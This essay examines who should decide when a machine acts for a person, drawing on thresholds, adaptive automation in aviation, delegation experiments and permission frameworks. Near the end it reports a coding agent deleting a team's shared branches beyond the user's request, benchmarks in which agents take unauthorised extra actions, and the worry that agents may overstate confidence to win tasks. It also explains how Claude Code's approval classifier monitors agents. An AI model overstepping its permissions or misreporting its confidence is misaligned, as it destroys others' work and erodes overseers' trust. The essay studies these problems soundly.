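Once the assistant has an estimate of p, these few numbers determine what it does with the bill. Whoever supplies L and B has therefore set much of the boundary, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Horvitz built LookOut with default values that users could replace. Users could also enter the two thresholds directly, one for asking and one for acting. As Horvitz points out, choosing a threshold directly still implies a view about harms and benefits. A bank that lets the assistant pay at 99 per cent confidence is, in effect, treating a wrong payment as 99 times as bad as a right one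 is good.

The numbers also depend on whose losses they include. Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that Ben owes 300 euros, and is considering taking it from his deposit. If L covers only Anna's embarrassment over a mistake, the threshold might be 0.50, and the assistant would take the money. Including what the mistake would cost Ben might raise the threshold to 0.90, and the assistant would wait. Ben has no access to the settings, so his interests count only if Anna, the bank or the software company includes them.

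These values can change from moment to moment. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Anna would know roughly what to expect if she gave the assistant a fixed L and B, but if it also estimated how busy or hurried she was, it would be supplying part of those values itself.

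The machine always supplies p, and the threshold is only as good as that estimate. Suppose the assistant reports 95 per cent confidence in each of a group of bills but is right about only 80 per cent of them. With L at 90 and B at 10, it pays them all, and Anna loses an average of 10 per bill, a result nobody chose when setting the boundary.

### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for whether the person would do any better. If the assistant is only 85 per cent sure about a plumber's handwritten invoice, a threshold of 0.90 would send it to Anna, but she may find the handwriting even harder to read and get such invoices right only 70 per cent of the time. The assistant might be 95 per cent sure of Ben's share of the heating and still do better to ask Anna, because she knows he was away all January.

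Machine-learning researchers call one solution "learning to defer". Developers train a system on past cases, the decisions people made in them, and the correct answers. The system learns to predict how well it and the person would each do on a new case, so no one has to specify which features make a bill suitable for Anna. It passes the case to the person when her advantage is large enough to justify her time.

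LookOut already learned part of its boundary in a simpler way. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate how likely a user was to want the calendar. After that, if someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a relevant example, and users could choose how often it retrained on the new examples. People still supplied the costs and benefits, but their everyday habits gradually changed which emails prompted the program to act.

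Unlike LookOut, which did not estimate how well its users would do the scheduling themselves, a system that learns to defer estimates how well a person would do the task, and it can stop asking them if the estimate is too low. That estimate may also be out of date. If the assistant stops sending Anna tariff comparisons because she used to get them wrong, it collects no evidence of whether she has improved.

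There are also reasons besides accuracy to leave a decision with someone. If the argument from personal autonomy is right, Anna may keep decisions that the machine would make slightly better. A system that learned only from correct and incorrect answers would take those decisions away from her, unless its designers counted her wish to make them as a benefit.

### Systems that judge for themselves

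An AI agent built on a language model can work without an explicit threshold. Anna might write, "Take care of the bills and ask me if anything looks odd." The agent has to judge what counts as odd, how much an interruption would bother her and whether a mistake would be serious. She hasn't given it L or B, and it may never calculate anything that corresponds to them. A developer can have a second model approve or block what the agent proposes, but then another machine is making the judgement.

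In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react to such an agent. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's computer. The tasks included finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

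The email task produced the sharpest fall in trust, to an average of 3.10, and the strongest wish that the agent would ask before acting, at 4.65. Pochampally and colleagues had classed the stakes of sending a wrong email to a professor as only moderate. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. The researchers suggest that people are particularly wary of actions that they can't undo and that other people can see. This explanation is tentative because the study had only one email task and 20 students, all new to this kind of agent.

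Students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The threshold calculation leaves it out, because a correct payment has the same benefit B whether or not Anna would have authorised it. An agent could therefore be correct in every case and still leave her worse off than calculated.

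### Do people always write the rule?

One could doubt that machines ever set boundaries, since people write the triggers, specify how good or bad each outcome is, choose the training data and decide to put an agent in charge of the bills. If whoever writes the rule sets the boundary, then people always set it, and saying that a machine set it only draws attention away from them.

This is right about simple triggers. When a warship's computer takes over at a fixed range, it applies a boundary that someone else set. It is also largely right about confidence thresholds, as long as people supply L and B, although a poor estimate of p can shift the boundary in practice.

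Learned rules are harder to explain this way, because training can produce boundaries that nobody chose or foresaw. After a year of learning from Anna's approvals, the assistant might refer every invoice with a spelling mistake and pay anything from a company whose name resembles one she knows. The engineers chose the method that produced this rule, but they didn't write the rule and probably couldn't have predicted it. Similarly, a board chooses a manager without choosing everything the manager will later decide.

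Engineers may be responsible for where a machine sets the boundary, since they knew that training might have unexpected results, but that doesn't mean they set the boundary themselves. Companies are responsible for decisions that their managers make. Similarly, an employer who trains someone and gives her a goal hasn't made all her later decisions for her.

The objection is more convincing if it is about who controls the rule, not where the rule came from. Anna can switch the assistant off, and the company can retrain it, so people still hold the final authority. But they can use that authority only if they notice where the boundary has moved. Correcting a learned rule is also less precise than changing a number. Anna can change 200 euros to 100 and know the effect, while retraining the assistant to be stricter about unfamiliar companies may also change how it treats her dentist.

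It also matters which people wrote the rule. Inagaki describes how operators can be surprised even when automation does exactly what its designers intended. The designers may have specified one condition for a change of control while the operator thinks a slightly different one applies, so the machine seems to the operator to act for no reason. Anna would be in much the same position if an engineer set the threshold and the bank never showed it to her. Knowing that a person chose it would not help her predict what the assistant will pay.

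### When there is no time to ask

The best argument for giving a machine this authority is that people sometimes cannot use it themselves. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes the engineer William Rouse as proposing that the aid will often have to start the change because the person who needs help is already overloaded. De Greef and Arciszewski agree that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the extra job of turning on the automation.

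Many designers nonetheless hold that a human should always keep final authority over automation. Inagaki calls this principle reasonable but doubts that it is always best, and tests it on a decision that pilots must make within a second or two.

#### The aborted take-off

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either abort the take-off or continue it and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

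The rule is simple, but the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start slowing the aircraft within one or two seconds. The alert might be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate.

Inagaki built a mathematical model that includes these possibilities, assigns losses to wrong and late decisions, and compares the expected losses when the pilot or the computer has authority. The best arrangement changes as the aircraft accelerates. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances. On these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should make the decision every time.

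This result comes from a model, so it depends on how often pilots hesitate and how harmful the various mistakes are. Inagaki also considered a less drastic remedy. An "Engine failure" alert means abort at one speed and continue at another, so the cockpit could display "Go" or "Abort" instead. The pilot would still make the decision but would no longer have to interpret the alert. In later experiments, Inagaki and colleagues found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority passed between pilot and computer.

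Which arrangement is best also depends on what people want to minimise. Inagaki reports a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on the scale of automation. Operators and machines finished soonest at level 6, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person, was best for the operators' mental workload. Someone still had to decide whether time or workload mattered more.

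A machine with authority can also make an emergency worse. As an Airbus approached Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally selected a mode that makes the autopilot abandon the landing and climb. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the aircraft down, but did not cancel the mode correctly. Following the accidental instruction, the autopilot treated the pilot's force as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

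#### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when a crash is imminent. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a steep climb and hands control back. Inagaki places an earlier description of such a system at level 6.

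Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the system pulled the aircraft up. Because he was unconscious, requiring his consent would have made no sense, and the system did not take any decision away from him.

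The harder case is a pilot who is awake and flying low on purpose. The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because an unnecessary climb could endanger a pilot in close formation or ruin an attack. In the threshold calculation, L is high, so the system needs to be almost certain before it acts. AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, says that recovery begins at the last instant. Waiting makes the prediction more certain and gives the pilot as much time as possible to act first. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a pilot who disagrees with the system can override it.

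Shapiro reports that tests of the system completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since it entered service in 2014, while Lockheed Martin, which helped build it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, and both come from organisations with a stake in the system's success. A count of lives saved also can't measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily. Still, both organisations attribute about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground, so even a partial remedy is valuable. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026.

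The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) cites researchers who found the system compatible with pilot culture but wanted more study of how pilots might misuse it or fail to use it. For instance, a pilot might take more risks, expecting the aircraft to save itself, or override the system out of pride.

Auto GCAS has succeeded in large part because its task is narrow. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, the system can measure how close the ground is, and it gives back control within seconds. Its engineers also fixed the condition for taking over in advance, so it belongs with the simple triggers. Its record is therefore poor evidence for letting an agent decide for itself when a person should lose control.

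#### Deciding in advance

A person who will have no time during an emergency to decide what to automate may have plenty of time to decide beforehand. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend software that lets soldiers specify before a mission when automation should take over, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate already does for US Army helicopter crews. They also suggest that adaptive systems should at first either ask for permission or announce that they will act unless someone overrides them. They make an exception for specific responses that protect the crew, which may start without permission.

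Anna could do the same to guard against fraud. Before going to bed, she could tell the assistant to block any transfer over 1,000 euros to a new payee until she wakes up. The assistant would act alone overnight, but within a boundary that she set and can change in the morning.

Advance instructions cover only what someone has thought of, and Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in triggers based on critical events. If a thief used a trick Anna had never heard of, such as dozens of small payments to shops she often visits, her rule would let them all through. An assistant using its own judgement might stop them. It would do her the least harm if it could only hold suspicious payments for a few hours. She could release a legitimate payment in the morning, but she might never recover money the assistant had moved to a supposedly safer account.

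## Who allocates decisions better, people or machines

In an emergency, a person may have no time to decide who should act. There is also an argument for machine determination that applies when Anna has all evening to look at her bills:

1. Whoever allocates decisions better should have the authority to allocate them.
2. Machines allocate decisions better than people do.
3. So machines should have boundary-setting authority.

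Allocating decisions well is a different skill from making them well. A football coach can pick the right player to take a penalty without being able to score one herself. Anna might make more mistakes with bills than her assistant does and still know better which ones to handle herself. Researchers can test whether people or machines are better at allocating decisions, but experiments can help with only part of the moral question of whether the better allocator should have the authority.

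### Who should label the photograph?

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people who delegate to an AI with an AI that delegates to people. The researchers recruited 449 people online to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Participants chose from ten labels for each photograph and earned five cents for every correct answer. An image classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3, labelled the same photographs and gave each possible label a score that can serve as an estimate of how likely that label is to be right.

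One group labelled every photograph themselves. A second group could press a button to hand a photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they were paid for each handed-over photograph it labelled correctly. In a third arrangement, the AI labelled a photograph itself if its best score was at least 0.717 and otherwise passed it to a person. People working alone had been right 71.7 per cent of the time, so people received the photographs that the AI, judging by its score, was less likely than an average person to label correctly.

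| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegated to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling, if either the person or the AI being right were enough | 89.9% |

People gained so little from being able to delegate that the difference could be due to chance. They also did worse than the AI alone, so a participant who delegated all 100 photographs would have beaten the group's average. When the AI did the delegating, the pair got ten more photographs right than the AI did by itself. This worked even with weak partners, and only three of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the joint score below the AI's own.

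### Knowing what one knows

A good delegator needs metaknowledge, the ability to tell which of its own answers are likely to be right. A delegator with perfect metaknowledge wouldn't need to know anything about its partner. It would keep the cases it would get right and pass on the rest, since the partner can't do worse on a case the delegator would get wrong. Both the people and the AI could have reached the highest possible accuracy this way.

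Fügener and colleagues considered three reasons why people fell short: they might not know a good rule for delegating, they might dislike using the AI, or they might misjudge their own answers. To test these explanations, they ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they pleased. The researchers advised another group to delegate any photograph they rated below 4. For the last group, the software enforced this rule.

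| Group | Photographs delegated | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who received the advice delegated more than twice as often, which suggests that they were willing to use the AI, but their accuracy hardly improved. Only the enforced rule produced a statistically significant gain over free choice, and even that group did no better than the AI alone, within the margin of error.

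The participants did have some metaknowledge. In the free-choice group, people correctly labelled 87 per cent of the photographs they kept and felt fully certain about, compared with 43 per cent of those they kept and felt least certain about. But on the harder photographs, which fewer than 70 per cent of people had labelled correctly when working alone, participants felt about as certain of the ones most people got wrong as of the ones most people got right. Anna would have the same problem with a well-forged electricity bill, because it would look genuine and she would see no reason to ask for help.

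Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to delegate but couldn't tell when they should. However, participants under the enforced rule seemed to give the easier photographs higher certainty ratings than the difficulty justified, perhaps to stop the software from taking those photographs. That would fit the evidence that people value control for its own sake.

### Can people learn to delegate?

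Machines may not keep their advantage if people delegate badly only because they lack practice or information. Fügener and colleagues tested practice in a third experiment, in which one group saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. This feedback made almost no difference. The group that received it delegated 12.4 per cent of the photographs and had an accuracy of 54.4 per cent, compared with 12.0 per cent and 53.4 per cent for the group without it. Both groups did much worse than the participants in the earlier experiments, which the researchers attribute partly to careless work during the pandemic. The experiment was therefore a poor test of how much feedback helps people who are trying.

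Information about the task has given better results. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to predict other people's incomes from personal details and let them delegate any case to an AI. One group could see how income varied with characteristics such as occupation, another could see how accurate the AI was for people with different characteristics, a third could see both, and a control group could see neither.

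Either kind of information alone raised the joint accuracy of person and AI by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Both together raised it by about seven points. People with both kinds did not delegate significantly more than the control group, so the researchers attribute the gain to people choosing better which cases to delegate. The task also took more mental effort with the extra information.

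This makes sense, because Anna has to compare herself with the assistant. Knowing that the assistant struggles with handwritten invoices doesn't help her much if she can't tell how well she reads them herself. A bank that wanted its customers to delegate well could publish the assistant's error rate for each type of bill and let customers compare it with their own.

General education about AI may be less useful. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they believed the AI would be right, but those who knew more about AI did not reliably delegate more or less. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite another experiment in which teaching people about AI improved the joint results of people and AI. Both findings can be true, because a person can delegate as often as before but choose better which cases to delegate.

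### How far the photographs take us

The classifier in these experiments is old, and newer systems are far more capable, but greater capability doesn't guarantee better metaknowledge. This classifier happened to estimate its own accuracy well. It got 77 per cent of a set of photographs right, and its average confidence score on them was 0.769. An AI agent built on a language model may be better at the task but worse at estimating when it will fail.

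Fügener and colleagues partly addressed this by blurring the photographs, which reduced the AI's accuracy to 54 per cent. People alone managed 48 per cent. When the AI delegated at a threshold of 0.50, joint accuracy still reached about 63 per cent. The AI's scores therefore remained useful on images unlike those in its training, but the best threshold was lower, and someone would have to notice that it needed to change.

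Each photograph also had one correct label, so everyone could agree on what counted as a mistake. Some of Anna's decisions are like this, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. But the decision whether to pay her brother's phone bill this month has no agreed correct answer against which to judge who is better at making it or at choosing who makes it.

The AI also did not really delegate to anyone. The people in that group labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers later calculated what would have happened if the AI had passed on only the ones it scored below the threshold. People who received only hard cases might concentrate better or get discouraged. Fügener and colleagues hope that people would find such work more interesting, but acknowledge that they would lose some control.

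The most important limit on the argument from competence is that the researchers chose the threshold. The AI supplied the scores, but the researchers decided that it should compare them with average human accuracy. Anna could adopt the same kind of rule and change it whenever she liked. The experiment is good evidence that a machine's confidence estimates can sort cases better than people who judge them one by one, but it isn't evidence that the machine should also have the power to choose the rule.

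### The work of choosing

Allocating decisions also takes effort. Bailey and colleagues measured some of this effort in experiments on automation triggered by brain signals. Participants sat at a simulated flight console, where they watched gauges for faults, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and held a moving circle on a target. The computer could take over only the circle task. In one experiment, it did so according to the participant's brain signals. In another, participants pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation.

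Each experiment also had a comparison group, whose members received the same pattern of switches as someone in the main group but had no influence over it. After the session, everyone rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

| What controlled the switching | Average workload rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's own brain signals | 58.6 |
| Another participant's brain signals | 63.3 |
| The participant's own key presses | 73.5 |
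| Another participant's key presses | 60.5 |

People whose brain signals controlled the automation reported about 20 per cent less workload than those who had to press the key, while the two groups performed about equally well. Bailey and colleagues see this as an advantage of the adaptive system.

The comparison groups, however, suggest that the brain-based system may have saved effort because it relieved people of deciding when to switch, not because it timed the switches well. A simple timer might have done the same. Automation that followed a participant's own brain signals had no significant advantage in performance or workload over automation that followed someone else's. Its only benefit was that people with a complacent attitude to automation kept better track of their instruments. Workload was high only in the group whose members had to decide when to switch. They also managed the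 fuel tanks worse than people who received identical switches without choosing them.

With only 18 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference in performance. The comparison between brain signals and key presses also relies on two separate experiments. Each turn lasted only ten seconds, and someone who has to renew her choice that often will find choosing much more tiring than someone who chooses once in the morning.

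### Suggesting a change or imposing it

A computer can suggest when to change the automation and leave the choice to the person, or it can make the change itself. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared the two. Forty people with no experience of the task directed simulated air traffic while watching a set of gauges. The computer judged their workload from their performance on the gauges, then suggested changes in automation in one trial and imposed them in the other.

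While the automation was on, participants handled the air traffic better if the computer had suggested turning it on than if the computer had imposed it. Clamann had expected the opposite for the more demanding mental work, because considering a suggestion is an extra task, but found no sign of this. The result covers only the automated periods of one laboratory task, but it counts against the assumption that a machine that is good at timing automation should also make the final decision.

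Calhoun (2022) goes further in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* and argues for letting the operator choose the level of automation. The paper calls such systems the forefront of teamwork between people and automation. Earlier, Calhoun and colleagues designed controls that let pilots supervising several drones switch between four modes, from manual flight to high-level "plays". According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, the approach looked promising, and the pilots asked for even more flexibility to combine several modes within a single task.

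Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, compare this kind of control to how people delegate to each other. They expect it to improve people's situation awareness and overall performance, and to balance their workload. The workload claim seems to conflict with the space-bar experiment, but the two systems involve different amounts of choosing, since a pilot who calls a play makes one choice that covers a whole series of actions.

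Reviews of the wider research don't clearly favor either people or machines. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 studies, most of them about cars and aircraft. Performance tended to be better when the machine changed the level of automation, while awareness of the situation and trust tended to be higher when the person did. Results for workload were mixed. Operators who controlled the level tended to use little automation, and some risked asking for help too late. But people also coped better than machines with events the designers had not foreseen, and mistakes about who should decide are often most serious in those cases.

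*Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) combined the results of studies published from 2000 to 2025. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. People's trust was healthier when they could see why the system was adapting and could quickly override it. So the evidence for letting machines start a change also gives some support to letting people reverse it.

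Giving people a choice doesn't automatically improve their results, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), operators who could choose how much information an automated adviser showed them about its reasoning used its advice no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. They were choosing what information to see, not who does the work, but the result gives some reason to doubt that more control makes people more accurate.

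### Language models as allocators

Most of this research predates AI agents that can discuss a task with the person they work for. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), language models make it easier for people and machines to delegate to each other and negotiate who does what, but researchers still need to study this more closely. For example, Anna could ask her assistant which bills she should handle herself, and argue with its answer.

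If a bank asks an AI assistant whether to leave a decision to a person or an algorithm, the advice might be biased. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), researchers asked language models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms at various prediction tasks. In a separate test, they showed models the predictions of a human and an algorithm, one stronger than the other, and asked them to bet on which would do better next time. The models were biased, but not consistently in one direction. A bank could correct more easily for an assistant that always favoured algorithms than for one whose preference changed with how the bank asked.

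An agent might also benefit from how decisions are allocated. The old image classifier gained nothing by exaggerating its scores, but an assistant that a company trains to complete as many tasks as possible could learn to sound sure in order to get more of them. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses this problem with a model in which an agent reports high or low confidence and a user then decides whether to delegate. Anna can't use such reports to divide up the work unless she can check them independently, for example by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with how often it was right.

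#### Accuracy against enjoyment

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same allocation problem. Each played a manager assigning a project to a human worker or an AI. The manager knew how accurate the worker and the AI were likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the work they would otherwise do.

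The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices of 200 people to estimate how they weighed accuracy against enjoyment. One percentage point of accuracy counted as much as about 3.5 points of enjoyment, on a scale with a maximum of 100. A human worker who was 10 percentage points less accurate therefore had to enjoy the project about 35 points more to make up for it. People gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to offering them a pleasant one.

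Thirteen of the 21 language models had exchange rates that differed significantly from the human one. Eight gave enjoyment less weight than people did, with rates from about 4 to 25, and the other five gave it more. In another experiment with 600 people, the researchers also described each project as low, medium or high stakes. People's exchange rate rose from about 3 for low stakes to 6 for high stakes. Most of the language models' rates changed much more. These models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when stakes were low and almost none when they were high.

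Suppose the human worker is 5 points less accurate than the AI but would enjoy the project 30 points more than her other work. At the human exchange rate, 17 points of enjoyment make up for the difference in accuracy, so she gets the project. A language model that requires 10 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy would need 50, so it would give the project to the AI. Both managers' arithmetic is correct, and measuring accuracy more carefully would not show which manager allocates better.

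### Better by whose standard?

The claim that the better allocator should have the authority assumes that "better" means the same thing to everyone concerned. It did in the photograph experiment, where participants earned money for correct labels and the researchers counted correct labels. In ordinary work, its meaning is less clear. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* cites an experiment in which a human and a robot finished faster when the robot allocated the tasks. It also describes a worker who feels tired after an hour of assembling parts and hands that job to the robot in exchange for another. The robot may well be the better allocator if only speed counts, but the worker has other things to consider, such as how her hands will feel the next day.

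Anna and Ben might disagree about what accuracy means. Anna might count a deduction from Ben's deposit as correct if he owed the money, while Ben might also require that he had a chance to explain why he was late. An assistant could then allocate these decisions perfectly by her standard but badly by his.

A defender of the argument could reply that the assistant should take all of this into account. With one weight for Anna's enjoyment and another for Ben's chance to object, it could find the best allocation overall. That would be an improvement, and if the assistant applied Anna's values more consistently than she does, she would have a good reason to use it. But someone must first choose the weights, just as someone must choose the costs and benefits that set a confidence threshold. The assistant's skill in applying weights does not show whose weights it should apply.

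Even if everyone agrees on the goal, the person who would decide best may not have the right to decide. An accountant may know better than Anna which tax questions she should leave to him. That is a reason for her to hire him and to listen when he tells her to hand something over, but it doesn't allow him to take charge of her tax return without asking. Her mistakes will mostly cost her own money, and the argument from personal autonomy gives her a strong claim to be allowed to make them.

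Competence matters more when a bad allocation would harm other people. Passengers want to land safely, whether or not the pilot enjoys flying the approach. If good evidence showed that a computer was better than pilots at choosing whether the pilot or the computer should handle a particular failure, the airline could reasonably require pilots to accept the computer's choice. The airline or its regulator would still decide whether the computer may make that choice, and could withdraw permission if the accident record got worse.

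## When a person has really authorised a machine to decide

Anna's assistant acts on many things that look like permission. She may have tapped "Approve" on a payment, left a setting at the bank's default, written a rule two years ago, or complained over breakfast about the price of electricity. If she is to decide what the assistant does, someone has to be able to tell which of these express her decisions.

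A person has authorised a machine to do something if:

1. she has the right to decide the matter;
2. she knowingly permitted the machine to act;
3. her permission covers the action and the harm it could plausibly do;
4. she has not withdrawn it.

A person doesn't have to foresee every action a machine will take to authorise it to decide. When Sarah sent John shopping, she didn't know which apples he would choose, but she knew the worst likely result was a bad dinner.

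*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI models that check whether an agent may act. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the operation the same and varies the evidence of permission, such as who gave it, how far it extends and whether it still applies. A refund may be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Three security experts independently judged 200 versions and agreed on 186. They had a written policy for each version, which people don't have when they interpret a casual remark.

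### Clicks, defaults, rules and guesses

A click is evidence of authorisation, but sometimes poor evidence. If Anna approves forty payments a month without reading any of them, she doesn't know what she is permitting. She may still be liable for those payments, but liability is a separate question from whether she really authorised them.

A default is weaker evidence that Anna authorised the machine to decide, because someone else chose the setting and she did nothing. It can become her choice if she knows about it, could easily change it and leaves it alone. However, the bank cannot tell from her silence whether she likes the setting or has never seen it.

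A person who gives a machine a standing rule has really authorised it in advance. This becomes a problem when the rule covers more than she had in mind. For example, "Pay anything from the water company" covers a 4,000-euro bill after a burst pipe, even though she would have wanted to see that bill first.

The assistant may also infer permission from something Anna said. If she complains about her electricity bill, it may conclude, perhaps correctly, that she would like a cheaper contract. But predicting that she would agree is different from having her agreement. The confidence threshold has the same problem, because even a very high probability that Anna would want a bill paid doesn't mean she has permitted the payment.

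Still, asking for help would be impractical if every step needed separate permission. Someone who asks a neighbour to water her plants has also permitted him to turn on the tap. Inferring permission is acceptable when the action is an ordinary part of the request, but it becomes less acceptable the more harm a wrong guess would do.

### "Clean up my branches"

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for a programmer. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. Some are only on one person's computer, while others are on a server the whole team uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

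The user's request did not authorise deleting the shared branches, even though the deletion was closely related to what she had asked for. She hadn't withdrawn her permission, but she may have meant it to cover only the branches on her own computer. Some of the shared branches may have belonged to colleagues, in which case she had no right to have them deleted. A wrong guess could also destroy work.

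Whether she authorised the deletion depends on the details of the story. If the agent had listed twelve branches, all hers, and she had read the list and agreed, she would have authorised it to delete them. She would not have authorised it if the agent had shown her only the pattern and she had pressed "Approve" out of habit. If she had once written a rule that let the agent run any command, its wording would cover the deletion, but she probably wasn't thinking of her colleagues' branches when she wrote it.

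Under Anthropic's rule, whatever the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch. The rule is too strict as a general account of permission. If an old branch exists only on the user's computer and she has already copied its contents elsewhere, the request to clean up covers deleting it. The rule makes more sense for a safety check, because answering a question takes the user a few seconds and a wrong deletion may destroy a week of a colleague's work.

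Agents are much better at keeping to stated limits than at working out unstated ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents do more than a harmless request allows. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), when researchers removed the sentence telling the agent what it was authorised to do, the share of cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeded its task rose from zero to 17.1 per cent. In a second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), agents took unauthorised extra actions in about one in five tasks. Both benchmarks were designed to find this behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. They do suggest that a user who adds "only the ones on my computer" does a good deal to protect her colleagues.

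### How Claude Code stopped asking

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code needed its users' explicit approval to edit files or run commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". At launch, users had to switch it on.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change. An October update announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except for a few special configurations that still started with manual approval.

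In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, takes over the user's job of approving actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval, because users can review the edits afterwards. The classifier checks most other actions, such as running a command or sending data elsewhere. It assesses what the action would really do, whether that is one of more than twenty kinds of risky behaviour, and whether the user permitted it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.

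When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, limits chosen by Anthropic's engineers. The user can also switch modes at any time. Since both the user and the system can change who decides, this is adaptive automation in Scerbo's sense.

#### Permissions that auto mode ignores

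Auto mode also ignores some permissions that users have granted. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule approving certain commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so they effectively approve almost anything, including deleting files. Auto mode still applies narrower rules but ignores ones this broad, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

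This may be close to what a user wanted if she wrote the rule only to make the prompts stop. But another user may have understood exactly what the rule allowed. She did authorise those commands, and the product no longer acts on her permission. Anthropic leaves her settings file unchanged, so the rule works again as soon as she leaves auto mode. She also has to leave auto mode, or run the command herself, to do anything that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve, such as sending secret data to an outside service.

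### What people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The company concludes that many users approve individual actions by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a person has really authorised a machine's decisions. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it checks, and boredom can't explain that rate.

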